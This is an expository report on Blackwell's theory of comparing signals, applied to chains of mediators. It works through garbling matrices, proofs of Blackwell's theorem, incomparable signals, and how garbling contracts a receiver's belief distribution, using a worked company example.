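# Blackwell's theory of informativeness applied to signal chains: how successive garblings and mediators change a receiver's beliefs

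## Signals, beliefs and chains of mediators

Blackwell's theory of informativeness, a part of statistics and decision theory, deals with when one source of information is better than another. The American statistician David Blackwell developed it around 1950 to compare experiments. Economists later used it to study the reports people make to one another, including reports that reach the decision-maker through one or more intermediaries.

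Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, give the example of a company in which the board of directors informs the chief executive, who informs a team leader, who briefs a group of engineers. They also mention politicians whose statements pass through the press and then a censor before reaching the public, and producers whose product information reaches buyers through vendors. In each case the final audience hears only the last report. Given how everyone in the company tends to report, Blackwell's theory shows exactly what the engineers should believe after the briefing, and how much worse off they are than if the board had spoken to them directly.

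The board is the *sender*, the engineers together are the *receiver*, and the chief executive and the team leader are *mediators*. A mediator sees only the message that the previous person sent, and then sends a new one.

### One message and one belief

Suppose the board is considering a project that is either sound or unsound. The unknown *state*, θ, is 1 if the project is sound and 0 if it is unsound. Before any report, everyone shares a known *prior*, which here assigns probability 1/2 to each state.

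The board has some evidence and sends the chief executive a "yes" or a "no". A *signal* is the rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state, and a *message* is what the board sends on one occasion. Everyday speech doesn't separate the two, but Blackwell's theory ranks signals, and a very poor signal can produce a very encouraging message. The terms vary by field. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls signals "experiments". Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses "information structure", "experiment" and "signal" for the same object. Information theorists call signals "channels", as in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017).

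Assume that the board's signal is right 90% of the time. If the project is sound, the message is "yes" with probability 0.9, and if it is unsound, the message is "no" with probability 0.9. The chief executive hears "yes". There are two ways this could have come about:

- the project is sound and the message is right, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45;
- the project is unsound and the message is wrong, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

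The total probability of "yes" is 0.5, of which 0.45 comes from cases where the project is sound. After "yes", the chief executive should believe that the project is sound with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. After "no", the probability is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. These revised probabilities are called *posteriors*. They follow from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a state given a message is the probability of both occurring divided by the probability of the message.

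It is tempting to read the posterior of 0.9 straight off the accuracy of 90%, but the two agree only because the prior is even. For a prior p that the project is sound and a signal of accuracy q, Liang gives the posterior after a "yes" as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ((1 − q)/q)).

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9 this comes to exactly 1/2. Liang's cautionary example is a medical test that is right 95% of the time for a condition that 1% of people have. A positive result is 19 times as likely in someone with the condition as in someone without it, but by the formula, a person who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having the condition.

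### The belief distribution

Before the board's message arrives, the chief executive does not know which posterior it will bring, but knows that it will be 0.1 or 0.9, each with probability 1/2. This distribution of the posterior, as seen before the message, is called the *belief distribution*. Two signals with the same belief distribution are equally good for any decision-maker, even if they use entirely different words, because a Bayesian's decision depends on the message only through the posterior.

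The two posteriors average to 0.5, which is the prior. The same holds when the prior is not even. With p = 0.1 again and the same 90% signal, the message is "yes" with probability 0.18, which gives a posterior of 0.5, and "no" with probability 0.82, which gives a posterior of about 0.012. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, which is again the prior. This is true in general because the probability of a message times the posterior after it is the probability that the message arrives and the project is sound. Adding this up over all messages gives the probability that the project is sound, which is the prior. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect new information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

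In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a distribution of posterior beliefs "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the prior. Their best-known example shows how much a sender can influence decisions under this constraint. A prosecutor tries to persuade a judge who will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. By law, the prosecutor must report the outcome in full. An incriminating result arises with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5. Otherwise the belief falls to zero. The average belief is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite reasoning correctly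 and knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The averaging rule applies to everyone in a line of reports. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, uses it for three managers, one above another, who each decide whether to buy a supplier's product. With an even prior, each manager's posterior averages 1/2 whatever the supplier tells them. (Unlike in a line of mediators, each manager sees everything that the managers below see.) Poor reporting higher up can change how widely the engineers' posteriors scatter around the prior, but it cannot make the engineers too hopeful or too gloomy on average, provided they know how poor it is.

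### Signals and garblings as matrices

With several people in the line, it pays to write each signal as a table of numbers. The board's signal, X, has a column for each state and a row for each message:

| X | θ = 1 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each entry of X is the probability of its row's message in its column's state. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1 because the board sends some message in each state. Multiplying X by the prior, written as a column, gives the overall probability of each message. If the board told the whole truth, X would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the columns were identical, each message would have the same probability in both states, and nobody could learn anything about the state from the message.

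*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal 2025) uses this layout for signals. Liang puts the states in rows instead, so every product below appears in reverse order in Liang's notation.

Now the chief executive hears the board's message and sends one to the team leader. The chief executive's habits make up a second matrix, G, whose columns are the messages that might come in and whose rows are the messages that might go out. Take one who always passes on good news and turns half of the bad news into good:

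| G | hears "yes" | hears "no" |
|---|---|---|
| sends "yes" | 1 | 0.5 |
| sends "no" | 0 | 0.5 |

When the project is sound, the board sends "yes" with probability 0.9, which the chief executive always passes on, and "no" with probability 0.1, which the chief executive changes to "yes" half of the time. The team leader therefore hears "yes" with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. When the project is unsound, the corresponding sum is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Each sum multiplies the entries in a row of G by those in a column of X and adds the results, so the team leader's signal is the matrix product GX.

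A signal B is a *garbling* of a signal A if it can be produced by replacing each message of A with a random one whose probabilities depend only on the message replaced. In matrix terms, B = GA for some matrix G with no negative entries and columns that each sum to 1. By Blackwell's theorem, as Kosenko (2021) states it, such a G exists exactly when every decision maker who maximises expected utility prefers A to B.

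A mediator can garble a signal without adding any randomness, by leaving something out. In an example from Liang, a person sees two independent readings of a signal that is right 75% of the time, which gives four possible pairs of results. Forgetting the second reading merges the four pairs into two messages and leaves a single 75% signal. The matrix for this forgetting has two rows and four columns, and contains only zeros and ones. Garbling matrices need not be square, because a mediator can use fewer or more distinct messages than it receives.

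The ban on negative entries matters. Rosenthal gives a signal E with three states and three messages, in which the second message can arise in either of the first two states, and a signal E′ whose message shows for certain whether the state is the first one. There is a matrix Γ with ΓE = E′, but it contains a 2 and a −1, which are not probabilities, so it does not describe a way to produce the messages of E′ from those of E. Someone who has received the second message of E cannot tell whether the state is the first or the second, and garbling that message cannot help.

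The rest of the line follows by repetition. If G₁ is the chief executive's matrix and G₂ the team leader's, the engineers face the signal G₂G₁X. With n mediators it is

Gₙ … G₂G₁X.

This is a *signal chain*, and each garbling matrix in it is a *link*. The product runs from right to left, starting with X, which is next to the state, and ending with the last mediator's matrix. Because matrix multiplication is associative, one can multiply neighbouring links first and treat them as a single mediator. The engineers therefore cannot tell from the signal they receive whether it came through a long chain of command or a single messenger with the matrix Gₙ … G₁.

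### What makes it a chain

The product is correct only under an assumption. Write m₀ for the board's message, m₁ for the chief executive's and m₂ for the team leader's. The assumption is that once m₁ is fixed, the probabilities of m₂ do not depend on the state or on m₀, and likewise at every other link. This is the *Markov property*. Under it the probability of a whole history is a simple product,

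P(θ, m₀, m₁, m₂) = P(θ) × P(m₀ | θ) × P(m₁ | m₀) × P(m₂ | m₁),

and adding up over the messages that the engineers never hear, m₀ and m₁, gives the matrix product. Blackwell built the same condition into the 1951 definition, where the second result comes from a distribution that depends on the first result and on nothing else. Arieli and colleagues express it by saying that mediators can filter what they receive but cannot generate new information.

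The assumption fails if, for example, the chief executive has visited the site and formed a view of the project, or the board has copied the team leader in on its original message.

A mediator may, however, treat different messages differently. A chief executive who softens bad news still satisfies the Markov property, because the softening depends on the message and not directly on the state. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) notes that a Blackwell garbling adds the same noise in every state, and contrasts this with a looser notion, due to Kim, that allows a different matrix in each state within certain limits. If the matrix could vary without limit, a garbling could add information. A chief executive who somehow knew the truth could ignore the board and send "yes" whenever the project is sound and "no" whenever it is unsound. Within each state this is a valid matrix,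 yet the team leader would receive perfect information even if the board's message were worthless. Comparing signals is therefore meaningful only if the same matrix applies in every state, a requirement that *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) identifies as a form of conditional independence.

Blackwell also proved that a Markov chain is still a Markov chain when read backwards. In the company, this means that the chief executive, having heard the board, would learn nothing more about the project by listening in on the team leader's briefing, though it could reveal a good deal about the team leader. The probability of the team leader's words, given what the chief executive heard and said, is the same whether the project is sound or unsound, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule.

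### What the receiver knows

The engineers hear one word. To turn it into a posterior, they need the entries of Gₙ … G₁X, so the theory assumes they know the rule at every link, but not the earlier messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same assumption for a single sender, whose receiver observes the choice of signal as well as the message. In the model of Arieli and colleagues, every mediator also knows the rules that those earlier in the line chose.

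Suppose the team leader says "yes" whatever happens. Engineers who know this ignore the briefing and keep their belief at 1/2. Engineers who treat the "yes" as if it came straight from the board raise their belief to 0.9 every time, so their beliefs no longer average to the prior. They are wrong about how the leader chooses what to report, and Blackwell's theory does not correct for that error.

The assumption that engineers know each person's habits is demanding in real companies, since they seldom watch the chief executive talk to the team leader. But the posterior depends on the matrices only through their product, so a long record of how often the team leader said "yes" when a project was sound, and how often when it was unsound, would serve as well.

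### The 80% mediator

The example from here on combines the board's 90% signal with a mediator who passes a two-way message on correctly 80% of the time:

| G | hears "yes" | hears "no" |
|---|---|---|
| sends "yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sends "no" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The calculation is the same whether the mediator mishears or deliberately misreports one message in five. Mediators who choose their matrix to suit their own ends are a separate problem, because the matrix then depends on what the others do. The 80% is the probability that the mediator's message matches the one received, which may itself be wrong. When the board's "yes" is wrong, the mediator repeats it with probability 0.8 and sends a correct "no" with probability 0.2.

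## Blackwell's theorem on comparing signals

In the simplest decision problem, the receiver guesses whether the project is sound and gets a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The receiver's best strategy is to repeat the report they hear. This guess is right with probability 0.90 if the report comes directly from the board, and with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if it comes through the 80% mediator. A blind guess is right half of the time, so the board's signal adds 0.40 to the expected payoff and the mediator's version adds 0.24.

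Receivers may face problems other than guessing. One might stand to lose far more from a bad project than to gain from a good one, and another might have five options to choose from. By Blackwell's theorem, none of them would prefer the mediator's version to the original signal. The converse, which is much less obvious, also holds. If every receiver is at least as well off with signal A as with signal B, whatever decision they face, then B must be a garbling of A.

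### How the theorem came about

The idea of ranking signals by their usefulness came from three mathematicians, H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman. RAND's list of Bohnenblust's publications includes their memorandum, *Reconnaissance in Game Theory*, under 1949. They counted signal A as more informative than signal B if, in any problem, a statistician could achieve with A every pattern of average losses achievable with B.

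This definition does not depend on how the two signals are made. In 1951 Blackwell compared it with garbling, a relation that depends only on how they are made, and proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original signal. He proved the converse, that a signal never more useful than another is a garbling of it, for two states and wrote that the general case "is not known". Sherman and Charles Stein soon proved it for signals with finitely many messages. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) then gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many messages. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) accordingly calls the result the Sherman-Stein-Blackwell theorem. Sherman noticed that the finite two-state case was already present, in a different form, in *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

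### The statement

A decision problem consists of a prior p(θ), a list of actions, and a payoff u(a, θ) for each action a in each state θ. Write A(m | θ) for the probability of message m in state θ. The value of signal A in this problem is

V(A) = Σₘ maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) A(m | θ) u(a, θ).

To calculate V(A), we find the action with the highest payoff for each message, weighting each state by the probability that it occurs together with that message, and then sum these payoffs over all messages. By Blackwell's theorem, V(A) ≥ V(B) in every decision problem if and only if B = GA for some garbling matrix G.

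The inequality is weak because extra information often makes no difference to a particular decision. Liang sets an exercise on the two independent readings of a 75% signal. The second reading does not help in guessing the state. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and the guess is a coin toss. The chance of being right is 0.75 with one reading or two. Someone who invests only when 85% sure would value the second reading, because two favourable readings raise the belief to 0.9.

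A decision problem includes a prior, but comparing signals across all decision problems does not require varying it. Suppose one person has prior q and payoffs u, and another has prior p and payoffs u′(a, θ) = u(a, θ) × q(θ)/p(θ). The product of prior and payoff is the same for both, so they act alike and earn the same from any signal. Bertschinger and Rauh use this rescaling to show that a ranking that holds for all payoffs at one prior holds at every other prior too, as long as the first prior gives every state some probability. Perez-Richet's *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) also fixes the list of actions, so only the payoffs vary.

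### Why a garbling is never worth more

Suppose B = GA, and you have access to A while a friend has access to B. You can always match your friend's expected payoff. When you receive message m from A, you can draw a substitute message at random, using the probabilities in column m of G, and then do what your friend would do on receiving that substitute. In each state, your substitute has the same distribution as your friend's message, so you take each action with the same probability as your friend and have the same expected payoff. You may be able to do better by using A in another way.

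After hearing from the board, the chief executive could roll a five-sided die and reverse the message whenever the die shows a one. That would put the chief executive in the same position as someone listening to the 80% mediator, with a 0.74 chance of guessing right. Because the chief executive could do this but doesn't have to, hearing from the board directly must be at least as useful as hearing from the mediator. The same argument applies at each link, so no one in a signal chain can expect to decide better than the person before them would have done with the same choice to make.

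You can simulate your friend's message without knowing the state because G is the same in every state. This works even if your friend's message did not come from yours. Suppose a consultant who has never spoken to the board is right 74% of the time. The consultant's signal has the same matrix as the mediator's version of the board's signal, so the theorem also ranks it below the board's. But someone who has already heard the board learns nothing more from the mediator and does learn something from the consultant. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) distinguishes redundant signals from lower-ranked ones by calling a signal "redundant" only if adding it to the other one never helps.

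### Why anything else wins somewhere

For the converse, suppose A and B are signals with finitely many messages and no garbling matrix turns A into B. The proof constructs a decision problem in which B is worth strictly more than A. This report follows Liang's version, which adapts a short argument from de Oliveira (2018), *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*.

A rule for using A gives the probability of each action after each message. We can write the rule as a matrix R, with a column for each message and a row for each action. The product RA then contains the probability of each action in each state. Since R has no negative entries and its columns sum to 1, R is itself a garbling matrix. The action probabilities achievable with A are therefore exactly the garblings of A, with actions in place of messages. F(A) denotes the set of all of them.

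This set is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Choosing at random between the rules that produce the two endpoints, with suitable probabilities, gives any point on the segment. The set is also bounded and includes its own boundary, because the set of possible matrices R has both properties and multiplying by A preserves the two together.

Suppose the person has as many actions as B has messages, and action k is "report message k". Someone who has B can report each message as it arrives, and the resulting action probabilities are the matrix B itself. Someone who has A cannot produce these probabilities, because B is not a garbling of A and so lies outside F(A).

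The separating hyperplane theorem says that a flat boundary can always be drawn between a set like F(A) and a point outside it. In numbers, there are weights v(k, θ) such that

Σ v(k, θ) D(k, θ) < Σ v(k, θ) B(k, θ) for every D in F(A),

where both sums run over all actions and states.

The last step treats the weights as payoffs. Suppose the person receives v(k, θ) for taking action k in state θ, and all N states are equally likely. The expected payoff from action probabilities D is the left-hand sum divided by N. The expected payoff from having B and reporting it is the right-hand sum divided by N. So B gives a higher expected payoff than any use of A in this problem, which completes the proof.

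With two states and two actions, the proof can be drawn as a diagram. Let x be the probability of approving the project when it is sound, and y the probability of approving it when it is unsound. Someone with the 74% signal can always reject (0, 0), always approve (1, 1), follow the message (0.74, 0.26) or do the opposite (0.26, 0.74). By randomising among these, they can reach any point in the parallelogram with those four corners. Following the 90% signal gives the point (0.9, 0.1), which lies outside. The line x − y = 0.48 touches the parallelogram at one corner and separates it from the outside point, where x − y = 0.8. This line corresponds to payoffs of 1 for approving a sound project, −1 for approving an unsound one and 0 for rejecting. At even odds the expected payoff is (x − y)/2, which is at best 0.24 with the 74% signal and 0.40 with the 90% signal. These are the same gains as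 in the guessing problem.

Börgers presents another proof, from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, which turns the question into a zero-sum game. One player chooses a garbling matrix G. The opponent chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each combination of message and state, and wants the total loss under GA to exceed the total loss under B by as much as possible. If A is at least as good as B in every problem, then for any losses the opponent picks, some G keeps the excess at or below zero. The game has an equilibrium, so a single G keeps the excess at or below zero whatever losses the opponent picks. No entry of GA can then be larger than the matching entry of B, because the opponent could make the excess positive by putting a loss of 1 on that entry and 0 on all the others. The columns of both matrices sum to 1, so GA and B must be equal. Both proofs have to show that one garbling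 works for all decision problems at once, when the assumption only supplies a good use of A for each problem separately.

If B is not a garbling of A, the proof constructs payoffs under which a decision maker would prefer B to A. These payoffs can be quite artificial, and perhaps no one at the company has them.

### Two tests that the theorem cannot rank

Blackwell first applied the theorem to a choice of whom to sample. Suppose you know how common a disease is and how common a certain gene is, and want to find out whether the two are unrelated or linked to a particular known degree. You can examine people with the disease, people without it, people with the gene or people without it. Blackwell showed that sampling the rarest of these four groups is more informative than sampling any other, so it is the best choice whatever decision the results will inform. If the gene is the rarest, however,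 sampling people with the disease and sampling people without it are in general not comparable, meaning that neither is a garbling of the other and which is better depends on the decision.

The company could easily face a choice of this kind. Let the prior be 1/2 again, and suppose that the board can commission one of two tests:

- A stress test, which every sound project passes and half of the unsound projects fail. A fail occurs with probability 1/4 and brings the belief that the project is sound to 0. A pass occurs with probability 3/4 and brings it to 2/3.
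- A pilot, which succeeds for half of the sound projects and for no unsound ones. A success occurs with probability 1/4 and brings the belief to 1. Anything else occurs with probability 3/4 and brings it to 1/3.

No garbling turns the stress test into the pilot, or the pilot into the stress test. An unsound project never succeeds in the pilot but can either pass or fail the stress test, so a mediator who sees only the stress test could not report a pilot success without sometimes reporting one for an unsound project. A sound project never fails the stress test but can either succeed or fail in the pilot, so a mediator who sees only the pilot could not report a failed stress test without sometimes reporting one for a sound project.

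The theorem implies that each test gives the board a higher expected payoff than the other in some decision problem. Two investments that the board can accept or reject are enough to show this. Rejecting an investment pays 0.

| Investment | No test | Stress test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| gains 3 if sound, loses 1 if unsound | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| gains 1 if sound, loses 3 if unsound | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

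The first investment is worth making unless the belief falls below 1/4. Only a failed stress test brings it that low, so the test saves the board a loss of 1 with probability 1/4. The pilot never changes this decision, so it is worth nothing here. The second investment is worth making only if the belief is above 3/4. Only a successful pilot brings it that high, and the board then gains 1 with probability 1/4. The stress test is worth nothing for this investment because it never changes the decision.

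*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* gives a similar pair of signals, each of which reports one state without noise and the other with an error of 10%. In the same decision problem, one yields 1.40 and the other 1.45. As in the company example, a signal's value depends on whether the state it reports without noise is the one where mistakes lower the payoff more.

### Why a single number cannot replace the order

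The usual candidate for ranking signals by how much information they carry is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. The *entropy* of a belief is its uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a belief of 1/2 and 0 for certainty. A failed stress test leaves no entropy and a pass leaves 0.918 bits, so the average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits and the mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. The pilot has the same mutual information, because the belief of 1/3 it can leave is as uncertain as the 2/3 left by a passed stress test. The two tests therefore tie on this measure, although only one of them is worth paying for in each investment.

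Even a signal with much higher mutual information can be worth less in some decisions. The board's 90% signal carries 0.531 bits, far more than the pilot. For an investment that gains 1 if the project is sound and loses 19 if it is not, the expected payoff after a "yes" from the 90% signal is 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. The board should therefore reject the investment whether the signal is "yes" or "no", so the signal is worth nothing, while the pilot is still worth 0.25.

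By the data-processing inequality, garbling a signal cannot increase its mutual information with the state. So if B has more mutual information than A at some prior, B is not a garbling of A, but A may not be a garbling of B either.

Mutual information is the value of a signal in one decision problem. A forecaster announces a probability for each state and receives the base-2 logarithm of the probability announced for the true state. The best policy is to announce the posterior, which gives an expected payoff of minus the posterior's entropy. A signal raises this payoff by exactly its mutual information with the state. Ranking signals by mutual information therefore ranks them by their value to this forecaster, and people facing other decisions may rank them differently. The statistician Morris DeGroot generalised the idea in 1962 by treating any concave function of beliefs as a measure of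 uncertainty, with entropy as one example. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that signal A is Blackwell more informative than signal B only if A reduces uncertainty at least as much as B on every such measure.

No other single number can reproduce Blackwell's order either, because a number ranks or ties every pair of signals, while Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked. Liang makes this point about the variance of the posterior, another natural measure of how much a signal moves beliefs.

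### Three or more states

With two states, if signal A does at least as well as signal B in every problem with two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an investment, then B is a garbling of A. This can fail with three states, as an example from Bertschinger and Rauh shows. Suppose one of three suppliers is a fraud, and each is the fraud with probability 1/3. A *naming* signal identifies the fraud half of the time and otherwise gives a blank. A *clearing* signal always identifies one of the two honest suppliers, chosen at random.

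For any yes-or-no decision, the naming signal is at least as good. For example, someone who says "yes" when supplier 1 is cleared does so with probability 1/2 if supplier 1 is honest and never if supplier 1 is the fraud. With the naming signal, they can get the same probabilities by saying "yes" whenever supplier 2 or supplier 3 is named as the fraud.

If the buyer must instead choose a supplier, with a payoff of 1 for an honest one and −5 for the fraud, the clearing signal guarantees a payoff of 1. The naming signal also yields 1 when it names the fraud, but after a blank the buyer has to pick at random, for an expected payoff of −1. The average is therefore 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2 for this average, but their payoffs give 0.) The buyer cannot garble the naming signal into the clearing signal. A blank can occur whichever supplier is the fraud, so clearing any supplier after a blank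 might clear the fraud. The clearing messages would all have to come from the naming messages. "Supplier 2 is the fraud" would have to become "supplier 1 is cleared" with probability 1 and "supplier 3 is cleared" with probability 1, but a garbling's probabilities must sum to 1.

Here the naming signal carries more mutual information, 0.79 bits against 0.58, and at least as much under every other prior, but it is not more informative in Blackwell's sense.

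The looser order that Kim and Obara (2026) propose in *Weighted Garbling* does rank the naming and clearing signals. A *weighted garbling* first multiplies the probability of each message by a factor that is the same in every state, and then garbles as usual. Doubling the probability of each naming message and dropping the blank gives a signal that always identifies the fraud. Garbling that signal, by clearing one of the other two suppliers at random, gives the clearing signal. Kim and Obara prove that if the largest factor needed is β, the original signal always adds at least 1/β as much to the expected payoff as its weighted garbling does. Here β = 2, so the naming signal always adds at least half as much as the clearing signal. It adds exactly half as much in the choice of supplier, since a buyer with no information can expect −1, the naming signal adds 1 and the clearing signal adds 2.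 Even this order leaves the stress test and the pilot unranked.

Blackwell's order becomes very demanding as states are added. In an example from the 1951 paper, a signal sends "yes" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. Any two-message garbling of it must send "yes" in the middle state with the average of the probabilities in the outer two. A signal with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 meets this condition. If the 0.5 is changed to 0.51, the two signals are no longer comparable, even though the changed signal is still mostly noise.

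Two signals that are not comparable may have a best common garbling, meaning one that is Blackwell more informative than every other signal that can be made from each of them. For the stress test and the pilot, it is a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. It can be made from the stress test by reporting "no" after every fail and a random third of passes, or from the pilot by reporting "yes" after every success and a random third of other results. The least informative signal that is more informative than both tests reveals the state half of the time and is blank otherwise. The board would get this signal by running both tests on the same project, provided the project's chance of passing one does not depend on its result in the other.

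An order is a *lattice* if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Bertschinger and Rauh show that Blackwell's order is a lattice with two states but not with three or more. They draw each signal as a shape, like the parallelogram above. With two states, the overlap of two such shapes is always the shape of some signal. With three states the shapes are solids, and every face of a signal's solid must be symmetric about the face's centre. They take two signals whose messages each rule out one state and leave the other two at odds of 2 to 1, with the odds leaning opposite ways in the two signals. The overlap of the two solids has triangular faces, so it belongs to no signal. If two mediators each received one of these signals, there would be many reports that either could produce, but none would be best for every receiver.

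## What one garbling does to the receiver's beliefs

Blackwell's theorem ranks signals by how useful they are for making decisions. The beliefs that signals produce give the same ranking and are easier to follow down a signal chain. The shortest chain has one mediator, so suppose the board reports to the chief executive, who briefs the engineers.

### The receiver's belief as an average

Let the chief executive be the 80% mediator, and suppose the engineers hear "yes". They do not know what the board said. If the board said "yes", the chief executive believes that the project is sound with probability 0.9, and if the board said "no", with probability 0.1. The board is equally likely to say either, and the chief executive reports "yes" after 80% of the board's "yes" messages and 20% of its "no" messages. So when the engineers hear "yes", the board said "yes" with probability 0.8. Their posterior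 is the average of the two beliefs the chief executive might hold, weighted by these probabilities:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

After a "no" the weights change places and the posterior is 0.26.

In general, let m be the message that the mediator receives and m′ the message that the mediator sends. Then

P(θ | m′) = Σₘ P(m | m′) P(θ | m).

To derive this, split the cases in which m′ arrives according to the m that came before it. That gives the same sum with P(θ | m, m′) in place of P(θ | m). By the Markov property, someone who knows m learns nothing more about the state from m′, so these two probabilities are equal. The weights come from Bayes' rule,

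P(m | m′) = G(m′ | m) P(m) / P(m′),

where G(m′ | m) is the entry of the garbling matrix in column m and row m′.

This is the rule that posteriors average to the prior, with the engineers' 0.74 as the prior. If they saw the board's original message, their belief would move to 0.9 or 0.1, so 0.74 must be the average of those two values, weighted by the probability the engineers assign to each.

If we replace the 80% mediator with the chief executive who passes on all good news and turns half of the bad news into good, the engineers hear "no" only if the board said "no". A "no" therefore gives them a posterior of 0.1, the same as the chief executive's. They hear "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and in two-thirds of those cases the board said "yes". Their posterior after a "yes" is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.633.

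The formula requires the engineers' message to be derived from the board's. A consultant who is right 74% of the time but has not spoken to the board also leaves the engineers with a belief of 0.74 or 0.26. But if the consultant's errors are independent of the board's, then when the consultant says "yes", the board also says "yes" only 69.2% of the time, and the chief executive's belief averages 0.654 instead of 0.74.

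### Contraction

Both mediators leave the engineers with beliefs that are averages of the chief executive's. Averaging the beliefs in a distribution this way, using all of its probability, produces a *mean-preserving contraction* of it, and the original is a *mean-preserving spread* of the result. So a garbling always gives the receiver a mean-preserving contraction of the mediator's belief distribution.

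| Who reports to the engineers | Engineers' beliefs (probability) | Chance of guessing the state | Variance of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| the board | 0.1 (1/2), 0.9 (1/2) | 0.90 | 0.160 |
| the 80% mediator | 0.26 (1/2), 0.74 (1/2) | 0.74 | 0.058 |
| the mediator who hides half of the bad news | 0.1 (1/4), 0.633 (3/4) | 0.70 | 0.053 |

The last two columns both fall with garbling because each is the expectation of a *convex* function of the belief, one whose graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Let h be any convex function. Since 0.74 is an average of 0.9 and 0.1 with weights 0.8 and 0.2, h(0.74) is at most 0.8 h(0.9) + 0.2 h(0.1). Similarly, h(0.26) is at most 0.2 h(0.9) + 0.8 h(0.1). Averaging the two inequalities shows that the expectation of h under the 80% mediator is at most ½ h(0.9) + ½ h(0.1), its expectation under the board's signal. This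 is Jensen's inequality, which Liang uses to prove the general case. A receiver's highest expected payoff is also a convex function of the belief, because it is the largest of several straight lines, one for each action. This gives another proof that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal.

The expectation of h stays the same if h is a straight line over the beliefs that the mediator averages together. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) uses this in an example where the mediator reports only whether a belief is above or below a cut-off, and tosses a coin if it equals the cut-off. A person who has seen two independent 75% readings believes 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with probabilities 5/16, 3/8 and 5/16. With a cut-off at 0.5, the report leaves the receiver at 0.25 or 0.75. Someone guessing the state loses nothing, because the payoff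 from guessing is a straight line on each side of 0.5.

For concave functions the inequality reverses, so a garbling can help someone whose payoff is concave in other people's beliefs. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, argues that this happens when pessimism can set off an irreversible collapse, such as a bankruptcy. Suppose a firm's creditors pull out for good if their belief in its soundness falls below 0.4. From a prior of 0.5, they pull out half of the time if they hear a 90% accurate signal directly, a quarter of the time if a mediator hides half of the bad news, and never if they hear nothing. Kirk describes the chance of survival as concave around such a threshold, but this holds only for priors above the threshold. From a prior of 0.3, the creditors would pull out without any report, and only information could stop them.

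### What can happen on one occasion

The contraction applies to the distribution of beliefs, so it doesn't mean that the engineers always end up a little closer to the prior than the chief executive. When the mediator hides bad news, which happens a quarter of the time, the chief executive's belief is 0.1 and the engineers' belief is 0.633.

The engineers can also be more confident than the better-informed mediator. Suppose the chief executive sees both 75% readings and passes only one on to the engineers. When the readings disagree, which happens 3/8 of the time, the chief executive's belief returns to 0.5, but the engineers' belief is 0.75 or 0.25.

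The engineers' beliefs can even be closer to the truth than the chief executive's. In 2% of cases, the board's message is wrong and the 80% mediator reverses it, so the engineers lean the right way while the chief executive leans the wrong way. In 18% of cases, the mediator reverses a correct message.

### From a contraction back to a garbling

The converse also holds. If a belief distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the mediator's, some garbling produces it. The proof gives the matrix.

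Suppose the chief executive, who believes 0.1 or 0.9, wants the engineers to believe 0.8 with probability 0.4 and 0.3 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.5, as it must be. To get 0.8 from an average of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights have to be 0.875 and 0.125. To get 0.3, they have to be 0.25 and 0.75. The weights tell the engineers what the chief executive probably heard, and Bayes' rule turns them into instructions for the chief executive:

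G(m′ | m) = P(m′) × (weight of m in the belief after m′) / P(m).

For example, the chance of sending the encouraging message after a "yes" from the board is 0.4 × 0.875 / 0.5 = 0.7. The whole matrix is

| G | hears "yes" | hears "no" |
|---|---|---|
| sends "yes" (belief 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| sends "no" (belief 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The general proof uses the same calculation. No entry is negative because no weight is. Each column sums to 1 because the weights on m, each multiplied by the probability of its new message, add up to the original probability of m. After m′, the engineers put exactly the intended weights on the possible m, so they hold the intended belief. Suitable weights exist even if we know only that no convex function has a higher expectation under the new distribution. This follows from a separation argument like the one behind Blackwell's theorem.

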